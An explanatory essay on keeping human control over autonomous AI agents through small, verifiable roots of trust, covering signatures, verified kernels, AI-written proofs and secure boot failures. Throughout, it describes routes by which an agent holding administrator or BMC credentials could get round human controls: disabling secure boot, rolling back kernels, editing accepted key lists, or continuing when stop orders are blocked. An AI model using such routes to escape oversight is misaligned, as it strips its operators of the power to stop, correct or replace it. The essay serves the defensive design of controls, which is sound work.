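# Keeping a small human-controlled root of trust inside autonomous AI systems

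## What a root of trust is, and what it means for people to stay in charge

In computer security, a root of trust is a component that the rest of a system has to rely on because nothing beneath it checks it. It is often small, such as start-up code that a manufacturer fixed in a chip or a separate security processor that guards a key. Other components can check one another in a chain that starts from the root of trust. Engineers devised roots of trust mainly to protect phones, laptops and servers against tampering, but the idea also has a use in controlling AI agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work on computer systems for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. Such an agent may hold administrator's rights over the machines it runs on. If people want to keep final control over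 it, some part of those machines has to carry out their decisions even when the agent, or an intruder who has taken it over, works against them. It is an open question whether that part can stay small, checkable and in human hands while the AI does most of the work.

A firm might hand its server operations to an AI agent that installs updates, moves jobs between machines, restarts whatever has crashed and answers alerts at night, without anyone approving each step. The staff keep the power to stop the agent, widen its permissions and replace the model inside it. They do all three through a small signing service, a separate computer that holds a secret key and uses it to sign approved decisions, so the servers can verify that the orders are genuine.

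### Hashes and signatures

Recognising an order starts with a hash function, which takes a string of bits of any length and returns one of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-line order or a model file of several hundred gigabytes. Any change to the input will very probably change the digest, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explained in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2002), which later editions have replaced.

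Security needs more than that, because an attacker picks changes on purpose. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) therefore lists two design properties for a hash function. It should be one-way, so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance. It should also be collision-resistant, so that nobody can feasibly find any two inputs with the same digest. For a 256-bit function without flaws, matching a chosen digest by brute force would take about 2^256 trials. Finding a collision would take only about 2^128, since n digests form roughly n²/2 pairs and any pair might match. Neither search is feasible, so a server can check a model file by comparing 32-byte digests instead of the whole file.

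A hash involves no secret, however. The agent can compute one as easily as the staff can, so a hash attached to an order is no evidence of who wrote it. A digital signature supplies that evidence. The signatory generates two mathematically related keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message M, the signatory computes

s = Sign(private key, H(M)),

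where H(M) is the message's hash. The recipient hashes the message again and computes Verify(public key, H(M), s), which comes out as yes or no. The scheme's purpose is that nobody without the private key can produce a signature that verifies on a new message. In the firm, the signing service holds the private key and every server holds a copy of the public key. A server accepts "replace the model with the one whose hash is h" only if the signature verifies.

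A valid signature shows only that the private key was used to sign exactly these bits. The order may still be foolish, the person who approved it may have misread it, or a thief may have the key. NIST warns that the scheme's security depends on keeping private keys secret, and that conforming to the standard does not make an implementation secure. Ross Anderson, in the textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020), writes that authenticity in security protocols means integrity plus freshness. He compares a stale message to an uncashed cheque that is seven months old, which is unaltered but no longer valid. A genuine order to widen the agent's permissions for one weekend would still pass the signature check a year later, so the firm's orders need a serial number or an expiry date.

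### Where the checking stops

The public key doesn't need to be secret, but it must be protected from replacement. If the agent could overwrite the key stored on a server with one of its own, the server would accept the agent's orders as the staff's. NIST describes the general problem, which is that a stranger can generate a valid pair of keys, sign something with it and pass the result off as the US President's. The usual remedy is a certificate, a signed statement from an authority that a key belongs to a certain person. But checking the certificate requires the authority's public key, which must itself be verified. The chain of checks can end only at a root of trust, which is a key and the code that uses it, both accepted by the machine without any check.

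NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry has a short definition, "a starting point that is implicitly trusted", and a longer one which adds that such components must be secure by design. The reason, according to the international standard ISO/IEC 11889 as quoted in the *root of trust* entry of the Estonian security glossary AKIT, is that the component has to behave as expected every time because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. The glossary of the US National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) more specifically defines a root of trust as a small component that measures (records a hash of) software and firmware, the low-level software stored in a device, and typically holds long-term secrets with which the system can vouch for itself.

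The trusted computing base (TCB) comprises all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the system's security policy. The root of trust is its lowest layer. Anderson defines a security policy as a succinct statement of what the protection is for, such as a rule that two managers must authorise any transaction over $1,000,000. The National Academies add that a TCB should be the smallest portion of the system that has to be completely reliable, so that everything else can misbehave without catastrophe.

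What belongs to the TCB therefore depends on the policy. Suppose the firm's policy lets only designated staff replace the model. The signing service might be only a few thousand lines of code, but the TCB is still large because it also includes the code on each server that verifies the signature, the operating system that runs that code, and the firmware that starts the operating system. A fault in any of these could let an unsigned replacement through.

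"Trusted" is easy to misread in all these phrases. Anderson follows the definition of the US National Security Agency (NSA), under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. His example is an NSA employee caught selling key material to a Chinese diplomat. Assuming nobody authorised the sale, the employee is trusted but not trustworthy. The National Academies instead define trust as a judgement people make, possibly based on reputation or business incentives, and trustworthiness as an attribute of the system that people should judge on evidence. Anderson's version suits the present question better because it covers components that nobody has ever judged. The firm may never have heard of the company that wrote the firmware in its servers, but it still trusts that firmware in Anderson's sense, because it has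 no protection if the firmware fails.

### The layers under an AI agent

An AI service is a stack of such components. A lower layer can usually override the one above it, because the upper layer relies on the lower one to run.

| Layer, from the top | What it does | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Passes tasks to the model and turns its output into commands | The operating system it runs on |
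| Model weights | The numbers from which the software computes each output | The inference software, which can load other weights |
| Inference software | Loads the weights, feeds in text, returns output | The operating system |
| Operating system | Controls files, memory, programs and network access | The hypervisor, or the firmware where there is none |
| Hypervisor | Divides one machine into several virtual machines | Firmware and the processor |
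| Firmware | Prepares the hardware and starts the software above | The chips, and often the baseboard management controller |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | A separate small computer on the server board, for remote administration | Its own firmware and whoever holds its administrator's password |
| Processor and other chips | Execute the instructions | Their designers and makers, and people with physical access |

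A model's weights are a file of numbers, which does nothing without inference software. The model affects the world through agent software, which treats some of the model's output as commands.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) sits beside the stack more than in it. It has its own processor and can control the server even when the server is switched off. On many boards it can also rewrite the main firmware, so a fault in the BMC can undo protections that the operating system enforces perfectly. Intel has put a comparable subsystem, the Management Engine, in virtually all its processor chipsets since 2008, and it runs whenever the motherboard has power. A layer can also be protected from the one beneath it. A trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors, isolates and encrypts a virtual machine so that the hypervisor beneath it cannot read its contents, although the hypervisor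 can still prevent it from running.

Credentials are the more awkward problem for the firm. Lower layers of the stack control the ones above them, but an agent at the top that knows the BMC's administrator password can replace firmware at the bottom. An agent in charge of server operations may well have that password, since updating firmware is part of the job. Putting the human control in a low layer helps only if the agent has no legitimate way to rewrite that layer.

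### Authority after hand-off

Hand-off is the point after which an AI system works and makes decisions without a person approving each step. A human control is authoritative after hand-off if it can still permit, refuse or stop an action no matter what the model or the rest of the system does. Several weaker arrangements look similar.

Owning servers does not by itself enable a firm to stop a command running on them. After the firm hands control to an AI system, it still owns the servers and the law will back its claim. But if its staff no longer have working credentials, they have to walk into the building and pull cables to regain control. A firm that rents its machines from a cloud provider doesn't have that option.

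Monitoring gives people information they may not be able to use. An alert that arrives two minutes after the agent has deleted the backups comes too late to save them. Monitoring becomes part of an authoritative control only when the agent must wait for the verdict before acting.

An agent that stops because it was trained to is the hardest case to tell apart from one that has no alternative, because the two look the same in every test where the trained agent stops. They differ when the trained behaviour fails, perhaps because the agent has read a web page containing an attacker's instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee that varies with the input and context. They imagine a probabilistic checker that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time and observe that attackers can exploit the remaining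 1%. If attempts were independent, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and a real attacker does better than chance by searching for inputs that work.

Training still matters. The firm cannot demand a signature for every restart, so the quality of the agent's everyday decisions depends on the model. Christodorescu and colleagues consider hardening the model valuable but rarely sufficient on its own, and want it combined with user approvals and restrictions enforced outside the model. Authority, as defined here, has to come from those approvals and restrictions.

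The firm's three powers also differ in what happens when a message goes missing. The servers won't widen the agent's permissions or replace its model without a valid signature, so a missing message leaves both unchanged. But if an order to stop goes missing, the agent carries on, so anyone who can block the order can keep the agent running. The firm could instead give the agent a permit that expires every hour unless the signing service renews it. A missing renewal would then stop the agent, even if the cause was a fault in the signing service.

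### Six conditions

For the three powers to be authoritative in this sense, six things have to hold.

1. The human-controlled part must be small enough to check. That covers the signing service and also the code on each server that obeys it, since an error in either can defeat the staff.
2. It must start unmodified. A flawless verification program is worthless if an intruder replaced it before the server was switched on.
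3. Others must be able to confirm this. The staff, an auditor or another machine needs evidence of what is running that a compromised server could not simply make up.
4. No consequential action may go round it. If the agent can install a new model with an ordinary file copy, the signed route is a formality.
5. The key holders must understand what they decide. Someone who approves a string of 64 hexadecimal digits at three in the morning, on the agent's own summary of what it stands for, has lent the agent a signature. Anderson counts neglect of the human components among the largest causes of security failure, and prefers to define a "system" so that it includes its staff and users.
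6. All this must survive updates and more capable AI. The agent's software will change many times during the life of a server, and later models may find faults that human reviewers missed.

There is already a real case of the last of these. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics beneath some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer family of algorithms built on different mathematics. They did not name the affected algorithms, but they are bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years out to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, NSA (2026) had told the operators of US national security systems to speed up the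 same move. It warned particularly about firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, whose algorithms may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Fixing a root of trust in silicon to stop the agent from altering it also stops the firm from repairing it. The staff can give the signing service a new key in an afternoon, but they can change a verification algorithm in a chip's read-only memory only by replacing the chip.

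## Making the trusted part small enough to check

The demand for a trusted part small enough to check dates from James P. Anderson's 1972 *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but any of them might write a program that exploited a mistake in its operating system. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks attempted accesses against a policy. It has to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

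The trusted part must be small so that people can confirm it meets the other requirements. A monitor with a gap looks the same from outside as one without, so someone has to read the code to rule gaps out. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) why normal use won't reveal a gap. A mistake in an access check produces no symptom until somebody tries something forbidden, which honest users rarely do. Protection code therefore needs line-by-line inspection, which is practical only for a small and simple design. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle economy of mechanism. Half a century later, *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, argues that AI doesn't change such principles but makes ignoring them riskier, because attackers now find the gaps sooner.

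The US Department of Defense turned these ideas into an evaluation standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983, revised 1985), or Orange Book. It graded products from D up to A1 according to their trusted computing base (TCB). For class B3, developers had to meet the reference-monitor requirements and remove code from the TCB that wasn't needed to enforce the security policy. Class A1 required the same features as B3 but better evidence, including a formal specification of the design. The standard left proofs about source code for the future, under the heading "Beyond A1".

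### Why small size is not enough

Careful programmers still leave faults behind. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Take the low end as an illustration, and suppose that faults occur independently. A program of n lines then has n/1,000 faults on average, and the chance that it has none is

P(no fault) = e^(−n/1,000).

For 250 lines, the chance is e^−0.25, or about 78%. If the firm's signing service has 3,000 lines, the chance is e^−3, or about 5%. For 10,000 lines, it is e^−10, or about 0.005% (one in 22,000).

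The formula is crude, since faults cluster and many do no harm. But even if only one fault in ten could break the security policy, a 10,000-line program would have just a 37% chance of containing no such faults. To raise that chance to 99%, its developers would have to reduce such faults to about one per million lines, a rate that ordinary testing could hardly establish.

Shrinking the TCB is still very useful, partly because less code usually means fewer flaws. Linux has tens of millions of lines, and one automated run over its kernel found 948 flaws that could let a local user gain extra privileges, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The larger benefit is that people can prove properties of a small program. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times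 the work.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers left out everything that could run elsewhere. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs on top of it. The remaining 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code control memory, processor time and communication between programs. A program can use one of these resources only if it holds a capability, a kernel-protected token that identifies an object and its permitted uses.

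The developers completed a proof of the kernel's functional correctness in July 2009. The version that Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *seL4* had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. They specified in formal logic what the kernel should do, and then proved that the C code does that and nothing else:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows.

The specification allows no buffer overflows or undefined behaviour, so the proof also rules them out of the code. The team used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years, excluding reusable tools. The proof was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of C, or roughly 24 lines of proof per line of code. Later extensions have brought the proof to well over a million lines.

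Correct code can still implement a bad specification. Further proofs show that seL4 can stop one program from altering another's data without authorisation (integrity), learning it (confidentiality) or interfering with the other program's access to resources (availability). Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. These protections all depend on how the system is set up. If the firm ran its agent and its signing service on one seL4 machine and gave the agent write access to the service's memory, the kernel would correctly let the agent overwrite that memory.

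The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where faults could remain. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines of start-up code have been reviewed manually but not proved correct. The hardware has to work as the formal model predicts, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, which let one program infer another's secrets from how long operations take.

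Heiser adds that the proofs apply only to a single processor core. So seL4 can't yet serve as a verified kernel for a large AI server with dozens of cores. It could still run on a small, separate machine that holds the keys and checks orders.

### Flicker and the verified cloud

*Flicker* (2008), by Jonathan McCune and colleagues, adds as few as 250 lines of trusted software. It relies on a special processor instruction that suspends the operating system, shields a small region of memory from other software and devices, records a hash of the code there and runs that code. The code then erases its secrets, and the operating system resumes. A program can therefore use a key without exposing it to the operating system, even one that an intruder controls.

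The 250 lines don't include the application's own code, the processor's microcode (the internal program by which a chip carries out complex instructions) or the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the component that stores the hash. Flicker also doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor run on every access, because the operating system decides when to start it. The firm could use Flicker to protect its signing key, but not to stop an agent that controls the operating system, since the agent would never call the protected code. seL4 is forty times larger, but it stays in control of the processor the whole time.

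In 2021, Columbia Engineering announced SeKVM, a verified hypervisor for cloud computing. A major commercial cloud followed in June 2026, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) released its Graviton5 servers (InfoQ, 2026). They include the Nitro Isolation Engine, which does nothing except keep virtual machines apart. AWS's existing hypervisor also handled device drivers and business logic, which made proof much harder. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the engineers moved isolation into a separate component, written in a restricted subset of the programming language Rust. The old hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it has lost its privileges and must go through the engine for any operation that touches a customer's machine.

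When Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced the work to researchers in December 2025, the models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines. By the release they had grown to 330,000. The confidentiality theorem has a form that logicians call noninterference. Write s ~ t if an observer who may not see a customer's private data cannot tell two states of the system apart. The theorem then requires, apart from disclosures that the policy permits, that

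s ~ t implies step(s) ~ step(t).

If the states look alike before a step and different after it, the observer has learned something private.

The proof covers only part of the engine so far. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that the core operations for managing virtual machines are done, but the handling of PCI devices and most interrupt hardware is not. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, by Saidi, lists the correctness of the Rust compiler and the hardware among the proof's assumptions. AWS plans to open the source code and proofs to third parties, but until then customers have to trust its claim that the theorem has been proved.

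This kind of isolation would keep another customer's virtual machine from reading the firm's signing key in memory. But an agent with the credentials of the firm's own cloud administrator could still delete the machine that runs the signing service, because the proof covers whether the engine carries out a deletion properly, not who may order one.

### Proofs written by AI

At seL4's rate, verification takes more than a person-year per 1,000 lines, which is worth doing only for a highly reusable program. AI has begun to reduce that labour. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents study existing software, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean, another proof assistant. On three real codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human labour, and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

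A much bigger project, by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, followed in October 2026. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The average is nearly 1.5 million lines per library, compared with the 200,000 that people wrote for the first seL4 proof. The theorems are about the compiled bytes that a processor executes, so they don't depend on a compiler having translated the source correctly.

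The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the AI achieved. Proving chosen security properties is a more modest goal than proving that a program does only what its specification allows, and machine-written proofs can be far longer than necessary. Still, a firm that could never have spared 11 person-years can now consider verifying the few thousand lines of code that carry out its signing service's instructions.

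A proof checker can check 180 million lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them. People do have to read the theorems and their assumptions. Suppose the firm asks for a proof that its servers never load a model without a valid signature. An AI could supply a correct proof that takes the list of accepted public keys as given, and the agent could then edit the list. Someone has to notice that the specification must cover the list too. Checking specifications has not become easy in the way that proving has, and in a system meant to stay under human control, it is the riskiest part to delegate.

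### Trust that moves into the tools

Most proofs are about source code, but a processor runs the binary that a compiler produces from it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a backdoor when it compiles the program that checks passwords. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the code that makes both of these changes. The attacker can then remove that code from the compiler's source, because the tampered binary will add it to each new version. Inspecting the source code would not reveal the attack, however short the code. Thompson warned that the same reasoning applies to lower levels, down to microcode, where detection is even harder.

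David A. Wheeler answered with a method called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler, A its binary, and T an unrelated compiler. The tester makes two new binaries:

stage 1 = s compiled with T
stage 2 = s compiled with stage 1

Stage 1 won't be byte-for-byte identical to A, because T generates machine code differently. But if T is free of the attack, stage 1 behaves as s prescribes. Its output, stage 2, should therefore be identical to what an honest A produces when it compiles s. If the two differ, either A doesn't correspond to its source or the build process isn't repeatable. T may be slow or buggy in other respects, as long as it doesn't contain a matching attack. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the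 widely used GCC. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so a person must still read the source to see whether it is malicious.

The seL4 developers check GCC's output so that they don't have to trust the compiler itself, which has hundreds of thousands of lines. On supported processors, separate tools prove that the compiled kernel behaves as the correctness proof assumes. The result then depends on those tools, and the seL4 Foundation concedes that two of them, Z3 and SONOLAR, offer less assurance than Isabelle. AWS also replaced one trusted tool with another for a verified component of its data-privacy service. According to Lean (2026), the code goes through a custom extractor instead of the Lean compiler, so the extractor takes the compiler's place in the trusted computing base.

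Replacing one trusted tool with another is worthwhile when the new tool is easier to check. But counting only the kernel's lines of code can overstate how much the trusted part has shrunk, because a firm's verified code still depends on microcode that the firm cannot read, and often on a baseboard management controller too.

### Where verified systems have failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that let several servers maintain shared data. They found 16, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers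 had proved correct.

Other searches for bugs had similar results. The 2011 paper *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, quoted in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, reports that about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, a verified compiler, found no bugs in its middle stages. Every other compiler in the study had bugs there. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a researcher used Claude in 2026 to test a verified version of the compression library zlib with unusual inputs. Extracts on the blog jmason.ie (2026) report that 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code, but did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program needs.

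seL4 has the longest record. Its Foundation has found no functional defect in the proved code since 2009, though it has found small defects in every class of unproved code that the kernel relies on. The faults below come from the release notes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) and *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025).

| Where the fault lay | Relation to the proofs | What could happen | Fixed |
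|---|---|---|---|
| Cache operations on 32-bit Arm | Assumed correct | A program with certain rights could crash the whole system | July 2026 |
| Switching between programs on Arm | Assumed correct | One program could overwrite a register value belonging to another | July 2026 |
| Virtual machines on 64-bit x86 | Not verified | A virtual machine and its monitor, acting together, could run code with the kernel's privileges | July 2026 |
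| Records of virtual processors on x86 | Not verified | A program with certain rights could crash the kernel | November 2025 |

The two faults on Arm are more instructive because they affected verified configurations. The cache fault was in every earlier version of the kernel. A program could crash the system even though the theorem was true, because the theorem assumed that the cache operations worked. The next release, 17.0.0, fixed more problems, some of which Anthropic had reported. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* places them in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs don't cover. That account comes from the organization responsible for the kernel, but it agrees with what outsiders found in other verified systems.

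Proof checkers and formal models can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in Lean that made a bogus few-line proof of the theorem appear valid. The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since patched it. Category Labs, which is verifying a blockchain's software, warns that a proof can miss faults when the implementation differs from the model the proof describes.

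Every verified kernel depends on firmware outside its proof. The seL4 proof applies only if the kernel has been loaded correctly into memory. An intruder who controls the firmware can load a different kernel, which the proof doesn't cover. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) disclosed a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, and said that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

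## Secure boot: running only signed code

The usual safeguard against a substituted kernel is secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage checks the next stage's digital signature and runs it only if the signature is valid. Phones, games consoles, PCs and servers use versions of it. Secure boot stops intruders unless they have the right key or a flaw to exploit, but researchers have repeatedly found such keys or flaws over the past decade.

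### From the first instruction to the kernel

When a processor is switched on, it first runs code that its manufacturer fixed in the chip, usually in read-only memory. That code is the root of trust, and it needs a public key to check the code that runs next. Apple makes both its chips and its phones, so it can put its own key in the read-only memory. Intel sells the same chip to many computer makers with different keys, so each maker burns a hash of its key into the chip's fuses, which are electronic switches that can change only once. Storing a hash instead of the full key saves space, since a SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes and a 3,072-bit key for RSA, a common signature scheme, takes 384.

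The firmware comes with the full public key K and a signature s. The first code runs the firmware only if

H(K) = the hash in the fuses, and Verify(K, H(firmware), s) = yes.

The first test shows that K is the maker's key, and the second shows that someone used the matching private key to sign this firmware. An intruder can write new firmware and a new key to the flash memory on the board, but the new key's hash won't match the one in the fuses. In Intel's version, Boot Guard, the first code to run checks only the opening block of the firmware, which then has to check the rest.

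Once the firmware has prepared the memory and devices, it looks for a boot loader, the program that finds an operating system and starts it. The firmware checks the boot loader, the boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel checks the drivers it loads later. Linux needs an extra step because nearly every PC accepts Microsoft's signature, but Microsoft doesn't sign every release of every Linux distribution. Instead, it signs a small loader called shim, which contains the distribution's own public key and uses it to check the rest.

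Each stage depends on all the earlier ones, so an intruder who exploits a fault in the firmware can switch off the check on the boot loader.

The chain also ends too early for the firm, because standard secure boot stops at the kernel and its drivers, and the signing service is an ordinary program that the kernel starts from disk. An intruder could replace that program without changing the signed kernel. The firm therefore has to extend the chain, for example with dm-verity, a Linux feature that arranges the hashes of all the blocks on a disk in a tree. The firm stores the hash at the top of the tree in the signed start-up files, and the kernel checks each block against the tree when reading it.

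### Who may approve boot software

Most PCs and servers follow a firmware standard called UEFI, the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface. UEFI firmware keeps four stores rather than a single approved key for boot loaders.

| Store | Contents | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One public key, whose owner can change the key exchange keys | The computer's maker |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | Public keys whose owners can update the two lists below | Microsoft and the computer's maker |
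| Allowed list (DB) | Certificates and hashes of software that may run | Owners of the key exchange keys |
| Revoked list (DBX) | Certificates and hashes of software that may not run | Owners of the key exchange keys |

The firmware runs a boot loader if the allowed list contains the loader's hash or the certificate behind its signature, unless the revoked list covers it. The owner of a key exchange key must sign updates to either list, and a timestamp stops an intruder from reinstating an older list.

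By default, the firm has no keys in this hierarchy, so Microsoft and the server maker decide which boot loaders may run on the firm's servers. The firm can install its own keys in all four stores, but it then has to sign its own updates. Even then, anyone who can open the firmware's settings menu can usually switch secure boot off. The baseboard management controller (BMC) often provides that menu remotely, so an agent with the BMC password may be able to switch secure boot off without exploiting a vulnerability.

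### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 7 of the firm's kernel has a serious fault and version 8 repairs it. The signature on version 7 is still valid, so an agent that wants the fault back can reinstall the old kernel. To prevent this rollback, a machine can store a minimum version number where the operating system cannot lower it, for example in fuses. It then accepts software only if

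the signature is valid and version ≥ minimum.

After version 8 has started successfully, the machine raises the minimum version to 8. The firm then can't go back to version 7, even if version 8 turns out to fail with one of its network cards.

UEFI's original design has no such number and relies on the revoked list, where each bad program needs its own entry unless Microsoft revokes the certificate used to sign it. In 2021, Linux developers added version numbers in a system called SBAT (Secure Boot Advanced Targeting). Shim and the programs that load after it each carry a generation number. Raising the minimum allowed number takes only a few bytes of data and blocks every older generation. But the firmware itself doesn't check these numbers, so it will still run a shim from before 2021 unless the revoked list covers that file.

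### What a valid signature shows

As with the firm's orders, a valid signature on a kernel shows only that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes at some time. It doesn't show that the approver read the code or that the code has no faults.

Secure boot also checks code only when the machine loads it. If a server last restarted in January and an intruder took over its running kernel in June, secure boot hasn't checked that kernel since January. A restart would bring back the signed kernel, unless the intruder has also changed something beneath it.

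### Keys that were not secret

In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly disclosed the PKfail vulnerability. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to many computer makers, had included a test platform key in its sample code, with "DO NOT TRUST" in the certificate's name. The makers were supposed to replace it with their own keys, but many didn't. The private half of the test key was found in a public code repository, in a file with a four-character password. Anyone with it and administrator rights on an affected machine could add new key exchange keys and then approve any boot loader. Security Boulevard listed HP, Lenovo, Dell, Intel, Acer and Gigabyte among the affected brands, with hundreds of models between them. The earliest affected firmware dated from 2012. A firmware update can fix the problem by installing a new platform key, or an owner can install one directly.

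The leak at MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, did more lasting harm. In 2023 a ransomware group broke into the company and published stolen files. Binarly found that the files included firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 116. MSI can stop using a firmware signing key, but the hash of a Boot Guard key is burned into fuses in machines already sold. Those machines will accept firmware signed with the stolen key for as long as they work, and the only complete repair is new hardware. An attacker would still need a way to write to the flash memory.

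### Approved software with faults

An intruder who can't forge a signature can often find signed software with a flaw to exploit. BlackLotus, malware sold on criminal forums for $5,000, did this. In March 2023 the security company ESET described it as the first known malware to defeat UEFI secure boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines. It exploited a flaw in the Windows boot loader that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The old loader still had a valid Microsoft signature and nobody had added it to the revocation list, so BlackLotus could attack updated machines by bringing its own copy.

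ESET disclosed another case, CVE-2024-7344, in January 2025. Seven system-recovery products used the same boot program, which Microsoft had signed. The program loaded the next stage with a custom routine that did not check its signature. Any machine that accepted Microsoft's certificate for third-party software would run the program, whether or not the owner had installed one of those products. ESET had reported the fault in July 2024, and Microsoft revoked the affected files six months later.

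Such programs keep turning up. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), published in June by a US group that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists 12 signed files associated with Acer, AMD, ASUS, Gigabyte, Toshiba and others. Most are diagnostic shells, programs that let technicians inspect and change a machine before the operating system starts. Their ability to change memory and protected settings is intended rather than a subtle bug, but someone signed them without restricting it. Each file works only on machines that accept its vendor's certificate.

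ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* followed a month later. It describes 11 old copies of shim that carry Microsoft's signature and have faults known for about a decade. These put far more machines at risk, because nearly all PCs accept Microsoft's signature. Mascellino (2026), in *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass*, says the risk extends to "almost any machine".

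Researchers will probably keep finding flaws in boot loaders. In a 2025 study of GRUB2, the usual Linux boot loader, Microsoft also reported nine flaws in two other loaders, U-Boot and Barebox, and warned that open-source projects unknowingly copy vulnerable code from one another. Each fix leaves in circulation an older version with a publicly known flaw and a valid signature.

### Faults in code that runs before the check

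Firmware does many things before it checks a boot loader, including displaying the manufacturer's logo. Many machines let their owners replace the logo, so the image is unsigned and the code that decodes it must handle arbitrary input. In December 2023, Binarly showed that a malformed image could take over that code. The flaws, which it named LogoFAIL, affected hundreds of models and firmware from all three main suppliers (American Megatrends, Insyde and Phoenix). Boot Guard did not stop the attack on these machines because the firmware itself was genuine. Each model needed a firmware update to fix the flaws.

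The server flaw that became public in October 2026, CVE-2026-97631, is the same kind of flaw as LogoFAIL. It is in the part of EDK II that loads an operating system over the network. As Quarkslab's *PixieFail* explains, this way of starting servers is popular in data centres because hundreds or thousands of machines may need the same software. The firmware therefore contains a complete set of internet protocols, which handle messages from unknown senders before any operating system is running. Quarkslab had already found nine flaws in that code, disclosed in January 2024.

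TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, published its advisory on the new flaw on 22 October and rated it 9.5 out of 10. A length calculation dating from April 2008 is wrong, so an oversized error message can overflow a fixed area of memory. An attacker needs no password but must reach the machine during the short time when it is booting over the network. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that a crash is certain, but that running code also requires knowing the particular firmware build. In a laboratory test, Google's researchers used the flaw to disable the signature checks. Secure boot was still on, but Google engineer Dan Holmes-Mitra said "the firmware booted an unsigned OS image without complaint."

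Despite the headline of *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, Harper (2026) stresses that the flaw matters only where machines boot over the network. By 2 December nobody had reported a real attack, although exploit code was public.

Google's AI-based review found the bug in May, and in early September an unreleased Anthropic model found it again from the source code alone. Anthropic then helped write the repair. Nearly every server maker depends on the networking package, but according to The Hacker News, it had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. Attackers may also use AI models to search for such bugs.

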